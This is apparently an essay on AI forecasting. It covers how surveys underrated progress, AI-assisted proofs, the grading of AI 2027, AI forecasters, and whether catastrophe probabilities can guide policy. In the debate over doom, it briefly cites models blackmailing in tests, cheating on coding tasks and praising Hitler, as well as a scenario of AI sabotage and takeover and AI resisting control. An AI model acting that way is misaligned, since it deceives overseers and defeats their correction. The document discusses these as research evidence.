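Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of a correct answer, even though it looks small. If the odds keep doubling at the same pace, a later rise from 25% to 40% will take the same amount of time. On FrontierMath, scores rose from 40% to 94%, which is four and a half doublings of the odds, or about one every two months.

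The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November a mathematician working with AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before the median forecast. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The psychologist Gary Marcus had called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few who saw this progress coming.

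People who publish at AI conferences know the technology, which should have given their survey median some advantage here. But few of them are mathematicians, and most had probably never thought about the question before taking the survey.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread almost as evenly as if they had been placed at random. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed that it is correct. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement.

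In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished work that yields to steady effort, which project managers predict fairly well, from work that needs a new insight. They suggested that because the hypothesis had resisted proof for so long, it probably wasn't about to be solved. Laplace's rule similarly gives a 0.6% chance of success in the next year after 167 years of failure. That figure was sensible while similar mathematicians were working in similar ways, but both the amount and the kind of effort changed in 2026.

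Forecasters had better evidence that autumn than the problem's age. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner the night before the announcement at which somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson, a computer scientist, answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis with most of the same consequences. The Metaculus figure probably lagged behind such news. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

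Claude did worse than the crowd. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the chance stays constant over time, even odds by 2035 imply about a 0.8% chance in any 40 days, while 0.05% implies even odds only after some 150 years. The comparison is rough, since Claude may have been judging one particular effort rather than all of them. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, because people seldom ask about a 40-day window unless something may already have happened.

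Some people did predict the proof. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet another reader a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. But a popular blog has enough readers that one of them will be right about almost anything, so the win is weak evidence of forecasting skill without knowing the commenter's other predictions.

Yudkowsky thought the proof was much stronger evidence of dangerous progress than earlier results. He argued that in those earlier cases AI might have been solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He is right that reaching a target named in advance is better evidence than a success chosen afterwards, for the same reason that a report of one early milestone is weaker evidence if journalists were watching fifty.

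Traders also raised the price of a contract on whether anyone would settle P versus NP before 2028, from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. By Bayes' rule, the rise requires a likelihood ratio of more than 19. A trader could defend that ratio by arguing that AI good enough to settle P versus NP before 2028 had a 40% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by November, and that weaker AI had a 2% chance.

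Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, partly because he thought the old price had been too low. He had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028, but he thought the market's 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days was too high and its prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The formula for accumulating risk supports him on the 37-day price. At a steady rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 implies only about 6% for the first 37 days. The 16% and 50% prices are consistent only if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof.

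### How *AI 2027* has fared

The most ambitious scenario, AI 2027, has done better than the surveys, although events have moved more slowly than it described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. An increase that was predicted to take six months but took nine has a pace of 67%. They estimated the overall pace at 65% in February 2026, and by July more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

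An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in December 2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in May 2028 at 65%.

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Grouping the predictions by subject gives 58% to 66%, while averaging them one by one gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which were less flattering to them. Some of the individual results were far apart:

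- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
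- AI sped up software research less than the scenario said, mainly because the authors now think it was helping less at the start than they had assumed.

One prediction was difficult to grade because companies keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. The authors' best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5. Open Philanthropy found the same problem in older long-range forecasts, where even a precise statement can be impossible to check because the necessary information isn't public.

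Revenue later exceeded the scenario's forecast by a wide margin. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The grades are self-assigned and involved many judgement calls, but a published spreadsheet lists every prediction so that others can check them. The scenario described its forecasters' most likely year for AGI, not their median, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they expected. The grades also cover only the part of the scenario in which AI is still fairly ordinary, because the sabotage and takeover can't be graded yet.

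### Mistakes in the other direction

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. The 2022 tournament's participants were far too optimistic about clean energy. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Adjusting every technology forecast to assume faster progress would have made these errors larger.

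The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had reached a verdict on five by September and counted four as wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

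The five predictions are a poor sample because a website chose them for being attention-grabbing, and some of the grades are debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate to say that in 2025 AI systems began to "function more like employees", which is close to the prediction the Ledger marks Altman down for. How late the leaders were matters as much as whether they were late. Todd found that someone who heard a company leader say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. By that measure the leaders were closer than the superforecasters, although they have products to sell and are among the people best placed to make their predictions come true.

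Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Recent forecasts have therefore been worst on capability, closer on use and revenue, and good on social change. The success on social change may not show that economists understand how slowly new technology spreads, because a forecast of no large change is easy to get right over eighteen months, as the no-change rule's success in the tournament shows. Such a forecast would have been right so far even if a large change were about to happen.

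### AI systems as forecasters

In 2023 GPT-4 entered a forecasting tournament and did not do measurably better than someone who answered 50% to every question. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that it couldn't. AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer tournament that August. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but warns that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

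An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that leads it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and estimated a 7% chance. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because all three could have relied on the same published evidence.

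Direct contests are more informative because everyone answers the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* how a team of the best AI forecasters has scored against Metaculus's professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
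| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so choosing good systems matters.

These contests mostly involve questions that resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander argues that the next task is to learn how quickly the systems' skill declines on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if some event happened. Estimates of existential risk depend on answers to such questions, and they also concern a distant, unprecedented event. It could help that researchers can cheaply ask AI systems thousands of questions to see where they become inaccurate, which would cost too much with human experts.

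### Testing views of speed and views of danger

The tournament's results are fairly strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI would improve over the superforecasters'. The experts thought the Olympiad gold 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the three benchmark results 2.2 to 3.5 times as likely. The four results weren't independent, because faster general progress would have improved all of them. If they had been, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, and someone who started undecided between the two views would end up 98% confident in the experts'. If the four counted as only one piece of evidence, with the Olympiad's ratio, that person would end up 79% confident.

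The same results provide almost no direct evidence about danger, because someone who expects powerful AI to be easy to control and someone who expects it to kill everyone can make identical predictions about MATH scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tested whether forecasters' accuracy on 38 questions was correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. A correlation in either direction would have been a reason to trust the more accurate side about 2100, but all the correlations were close to zero. A link could still exist, because 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

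Speed still affects risk estimates indirectly. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those medians and moves from 30% to 90% confidence in rapid progress after seeing the results of 2026 would raise their overall estimate from 4.4% to 9.2%. Further benchmark results could raise it to at most 10%.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have agreed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does agree, that will favor the experts' view of the speed of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of nine, but it won't settle whether the AGI is dangerous.

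## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known test people's views of how fast AI improves, but hardly test their views of how dangerous it is. Some critics conclude that nobody has good grounds for giving a figure such as a 5% chance of human extinction. Others go further and call such figures meaningless.

### The case against using the numbers

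The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case. They accept these forecasts as research and think that companies may find them helpful. They object only to governments relying on them, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that they could not reasonably reject.
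2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways: by how often similar events have happened, by a theory of how the event comes about, or by a record of good judgement.
3. Nothing similar to extinction caused by AI has ever happened.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
5. No forecaster's record shows skill at judging this risk.
6. Governments should therefore not restrict AI development because of such probabilities.

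The two have kept this position. Their 2025 essay, the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, repeats the argument and adds that the effects of AI policies are as uncertain as the risk. In May 2026 they again set out the drawbacks of drastic measures, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, says their first objection is that such measures restrict people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm. The 2025 essay does put more weight on gathering evidence, and it advises governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect.

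### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no event has a perfect reference class. They suggest that an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is tolerable. For human extinction from AI, the choice of reference class can change the estimate by a factor of hundreds.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people have to judge many important risks without a clear reference class. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its users put the chance at 34% within days, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

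Hickman chose the example knowing how it ended, so it is weak evidence that such forecasts usually work. It does show that a forecast can be useful without a neat set of past cases. But the people using that forecast could watch an army gather and learned the outcome within eleven weeks, while forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable way to correct themselves.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause one. In early 2025 they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled that out. For AI, the nearest equivalents are comparisons with the brain's computing power, which give no evidence about whether people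 would lose control, and step-by-step arguments such as Carlsmith's, in which each probability is still somebody's judgement. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore largely right as objections to any particular number.

### Trusting the forecaster

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer. One explanation was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

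They also argue that a track record could never reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except for giving 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

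The test is so slow because the two forecasters follow the same rule for 99% of the events. Anyone who suspects exaggeration can check the small probabilities separately. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecaster expects about three to happen, and almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Exaggeration on that scale is therefore detectable. But skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI, which is why premise 5 still stands.

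They also suspect that scoring rules push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and is wrong. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%, which is also the right figure for a bet.

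### What a number adds to words

Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that people need a way to say how unlikely something is, and that percentages do this better than adverbs. Astronauts are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. If a good forecasting team gives an event a 17% chance, clients who act on that figure will do better over time than clients who act on 38%. Alexander adds that anyone who objects to calling the figure a probability can give it another name and use it in the same way.

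This is a good answer to people who think that single events have no probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander on the principle and say that their own objection is empirical. They also doubt that numbers communicate well in practice. For example, Lina Khan, who then chaired the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would have used the word for someone whose estimate was roughly a thousandth of that.

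Numbers do make mistakes easier to catch. Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, an event they give a 1% chance. By the averaging rule for credences, this person's estimate should already be at least one in 100,000, since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000. Hickman did not notice the inconsistency, and nobody could have found it if the example had used "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of numbers.

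Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, makes a related case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. American economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he argues that similar surveys about existential risk would make it easier to see where people in a policy debate disagree. However, economists can soon check inflation forecasts against the actual figures, whereas a survey about extinction can only record how opinion changes.

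Defenders also argue that nobody can avoid having a probability, because decisions imply one. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would remove a share $r$ of a risk $p$ of losing $L$. Someone who weighs expected costs and benefits should adopt it if

$$p\,r\,L > C$$

A government that rejects a $10 billion measure that would halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%, whether or not anyone has stated that figure.

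But one decision gives only a limit on $p$, and only if the government decides in this way and trusts the other numbers. It may instead reject the measure for violating a right, just as it may refuse to search homes without a warrant whatever the expected benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore oppose a restriction without implying that the risk is small. They can't avoid probabilities altogether, because they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman points out that this raises the question of how large the increase would be.

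### Evidence and ignorance behind the same figure

A more serious complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. If a coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, the credence that the next toss is heads is 50%. The credence is also 50% for an unknown process that produces either "heads" or "tails", if we assume, as Laplace did, that every long-run frequency of heads is equally likely, even though no results from that process have been observed.

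| | Tested coin | Unknown process |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads next time | 50% | 50% |
| The same, after ten more results that are all heads | 50.05% | 92% |
| Chance that the next ten results are all heads | 0.1% | 9% |

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this difference the weight of the evidence. It doesn't affect a single bet on the next result, but it matters a great deal to a decision about whether to pay for more research, which would be almost worthless for the coin and very valuable for the unknown process.

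Alexander uses a similar comparison to argue that a probability need not show how much its author knows, because people can ask what a 50% estimate is based on. Bayesians can add that the table consists of probabilities, so their theory already captures the difference. Both replies are correct, but a survey that reports only a median of 5% omits that information. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two identical estimates can call for different decisions. They argue that AI forecasts lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

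Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, but that nobody is in that position. Even the 50% is doubtful. Suppose humanity dies only if four safeguards all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. The risk is about 6% if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that in a model with several layers of protection, someone with no reason to favour any answer should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

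Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single figure with three that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The strength of the evidence for rolling a star ("belief") is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. If you ignore the unseen sides, the probability is

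$$\frac{C}{C+N} = \frac{1/6}{1/6+2/6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might mean $C = 0.25$, $N = 0.75$ and no ignorance. The same formula gives 25% for $C = 0.001$, $N = 0.003$ and $I = 0.996$, which describes someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

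Those questions are worth asking, but the arithmetic is less reliable. If the second expert split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the 25% would become 50%. Combining experts' answers is harder still. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that these figures are as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as probabilities are.

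### The Popperian objection

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reject the practice of assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe. Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them. On this view, a high credence in an untested story is a fact about the person who holds it and adds nothing to knowledge.

Vaden Masrani applies one of Popper's arguments to AI in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries and nobody can know today what those will be. Masrani extends this to probabilities, because a forecaster would have to assign them to events that nobody has yet imagined. The argument applies to an unconditional "10% chance of catastrophe from AI", but not to conditional predictions of the form "if this happens, then that will". Masrani also thinks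 it arbitrary to rely on experts' credences, since someone has to choose the experts.

The difficulty is real, since new discoveries upset many forecasts about AI in mathematics. But the argument doesn't prove that historical events can't be given probabilities. A forecaster need not list every future discovery, because "AI causes extinction by 2100" and "it does not" together cover every possibility. Some long-range forecasts have also done well, such as those of the nuclear experts in Tetlock's study.

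*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, also by Masrani, recommends that instead of assigning credences, people propose courses of action, criticise them and choose the one that best survives, repeating this in proportion to the importance of the decision. This is sensible advice, and a government could follow it without agreeing on a probability. But judging how much effort a danger deserves involves some idea of how likely and how bad it is. In the debate *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Liron Shapira defended the Bayesian side against Masrani and Ben Chugg, both Popperians. One of the Popperians said that probability is a poor tool for reasoning about a chaotic future, and a reader replied that this depends on whether that future is near or far.

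### Three charges of unfalsifiability

Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fails this test. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a financial interest in the dispute. Their essay combines three charges that need different replies.

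The book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. If somebody builds it that way and people are still thriving decades later, the book will have been wrong. The broadest objection, that the claim predicts nothing, is therefore mistaken. The opposite claim, that superintelligent AI will never kill everyone, is harder to test, since only extinction could refute it.

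A narrower criticism is that the case for catastrophe makes no near-term predictions. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier AI systems, much as the theory of asteroid impacts can be tested on small asteroids. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange drives that only partly overlap with what people want. Barnett and colleagues respond that people should then sometimes catch such systems plotting against humanity, but that this rarely if ever happens despite millions of daily conversations.

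S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no present model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, the absence of plots is equally likely under both views and should hardly change anyone's mind. But then the pessimists can't cite it as evidence either, and a high estimate rests mostly on theory. A reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. Theory can count, but a theory that nobody has been able to test deserves less confidence than the book's title expresses.

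Whether a view's early predictions distinguish it from a rival view also depends on the rival. Results such as the mathematics gold medal count against the view that AI would remain weak, but not against the view that it will be both powerful and safe.

The remaining charge is that people who hold the view explain away every result. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then called both compatible with their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to produce it. But they also cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler as support for their theory. By the averaging rule, they can't treat only the bad behaviour as evidence.

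Their critics are open to the same charge. Barnett and colleagues answer the list by saying that all of this behaviour is human, since people also cheat, blackmail and hate. But models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done. S.K. offers a better test, which is the obsession with spirals that several chatbots have shown. That is hard to describe as an ordinary human drive, but it is harmless in itself and gives little evidence about whether a more capable system would kill anyone.

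### What would change people's minds

People can answer the charge of explaining everything away by saying in advance what would move them. Some on each side have done so.

| Who | What would have to happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They come to accept a forecast that AI will soon match people, by a definition more demanding than passing exams | They would support making a safe transition a global priority |
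| The *AI 2027* team, as S.K. quotes them | The first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in English that faithfully shows their thinking | Their story would be "more optimistic" |

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but cannot defeat everyone. They argue that developers can find and correct problems during this stage. A sudden jump past it would undermine their argument.

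The condition about readable reasoning is especially useful because researchers could check it before any disaster, and it doesn't depend on anyone changing their opinion. Researchers would still need a way to tell whether the reasoning was faithful. Even repeated mass deaths caused by AI would have changed the views of the sceptics in the 2023 study very little.

### What doubt about the numbers does not settle

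Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates. Suppose a restriction is justified only if the risk is above 1%, and the estimates run from 0.01% to 10%. If the government discards the estimates, it has no more reason to think the risk is below 1% than above it. One could just as well ask for policies that help even if the risk is high. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk also lacks a base rate, a tested theory and a track record.

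Others draw the opposite conclusion. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. But somebody still has to judge whether the chance is at least 1%, and that probability is in dispute. Lohn expects that admitting ignorance could make catastrophe look alarmingly plausible and lead to more aggressive policies. The same ignorance makes it plausible that those policies would backfire, for example by leaving the most powerful AI to a less careful developer.

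The decisive premise in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their first, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a judgement about what governments owe their citizens, and doubts about forecasting have no bearing on it. People who fear AI can answer that a government also owes a justification to those it allows companies to endanger, and that reasonable people can also reject the belief that the danger is negligible.

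## Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

A government that trusts none of the published estimates still has to decide what AI developers may do. It can use a range of probabilities, or a decision rule that doesn't require any. Either way, it has to judge how good or bad each outcome would be, and people disagree about that too.

### A range instead of a number

An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. The best-known argument for it uses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described in 1961. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out four bets on a marble drawn at random.

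| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single credence in blue fits both choices. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that red is more probable than blue. Bets 3 and 4 both also win on yellow, so preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies that blue is more probable than red. People seem to be avoiding the bets whose chances they don't know. Some experiments have found this pattern less often than its fame suggests, and it may partly reflect suspicion that whoever offers a bet on blue knows what is in the urn.

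Defenders of imprecise probabilities think the pattern can be reasonable. They say a person's credence in blue should be the whole range from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers often picture such a set of credences as a committee whose members each hold one precise credence. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule, and the updated credences form the new set.

For example, suppose a committee's credences that advanced AI is dangerous run from 0.4% to 25%, about the same gap as between the superforecasters of 2022 and the summit attendees of 2026. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of danger moves the range to between 3.9% and 77%. The new range is wider in percentage points, but it can still settle a decision that the old one could not.

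### Sets that never narrow

Evidence may not change a very wide set of credences at all, which philosophers call inertia. Suppose the set contains every credence between 0 and 1, excluding 0 and 1 themselves. Evidence that raises a credence of 1% to 9% also raises a credence of 0.1% to 1%, so the set still contains 1%. Every other value is replaced in the same way, so the set is identical before and after the evidence.

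The problem also arises with long runs of data. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads 1,000 times in a row, a committee member who started as if they had already seen a million tosses, nearly all tails, would still give the next toss only about a 0.1% chance of heads. If members may start with the equivalent of at most ten imaginary tosses, they all put the chance of heads above 99% after the same run.

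Leaving out credences that barely respond to evidence solves the problem of belief inertia, but Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this gives up the main reason for using sets of credences. People use sets because the evidence is too thin to justify one number. By the same reasoning, they should include every credence the evidence allows, which at the start is nearly all of them. Choosing a narrower set is partly a personal judgement, like choosing an ordinary prior. Bradley replies that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

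A rule called Alpha Cut instead drops members that predicted the evidence much worse than the best member. *Ambiguity, Coherence, and Performance* compares it with other rules and finds that it has its own problems. *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* (Xu, 2025) adds that inertia can make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence, even though that order seems irrelevant.

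For AI, the practical option is to use a range of probabilities that some actual group of informed people would defend. Choosing the group means judging whom to listen to, and analysts should state that judgement openly.

### One table, several rules

The payoffs in this invented example measure how good each outcome is for society.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 100 | −1,000 |
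| Paced development | 70 | −200 |

If $p$ is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value of unrestricted development is $100(1-p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p$, and that of pacing is $70 - 270p$. Pacing is better when

$$p > \frac{30}{830} \approx 3.6\%$$

A person at 0.4% should therefore oppose pacing and a person at 25% should support it.

With a set of credences $P$, each option has a set of expected values, one for every member:

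$$\mathbf{E}_P(f) = \left\{ \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f(\omega) : p \in P \right\}$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible state of the world and $f(\omega)$ is the option's value in that state. Across the set of probabilities from 0.4% to 25%, the expected value of unrestricted development ranges from 95.6 down to −175, and that of pacing from 68.9 down to 2.5. Unrestricted development is better under some probabilities in the set and pacing is better under others, so the set doesn't determine which to choose. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that people should sometimes accept this and call the comparison indeterminate. But a government that suspends judgement still ends up with one policy or the other.

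More evidence would help settle the choice. Evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 10 would put every probability in the set above 3.6%, and pacing would be the better policy under all of them. Equally strong evidence of safety would move the range to between 0.04% and 3.2%, and unrestricted development would be the better policy throughout that range.

Three other rules can give an answer without more evidence.

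- Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000 and −200, so it chooses pacing. A version for sets of credences compares the lowest expected values, −175 and 2.5, and also chooses pacing.
- Minimax regret looks at how much each option loses compared with the best option in the same state. Pacing loses 30 if AI is safe. Unrestricted development loses 800 if AI is dangerous. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum loss, which is pacing.
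- Robust satisficing, as Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it, asks what outcome would be good enough and chooses the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If anything above −250 is good enough, pacing qualifies in both states and unrestricted development in one.

Each rule has a drawback. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. In the table, maximin would choose pacing even if pacing yielded −900 when AI is safe and −999 when it is dangerous. The result of robust satisficing depends on the threshold for a good enough outcome. If the threshold were 80, unrestricted development would meet it in one state and pacing in neither.

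### When a rival would take the lead

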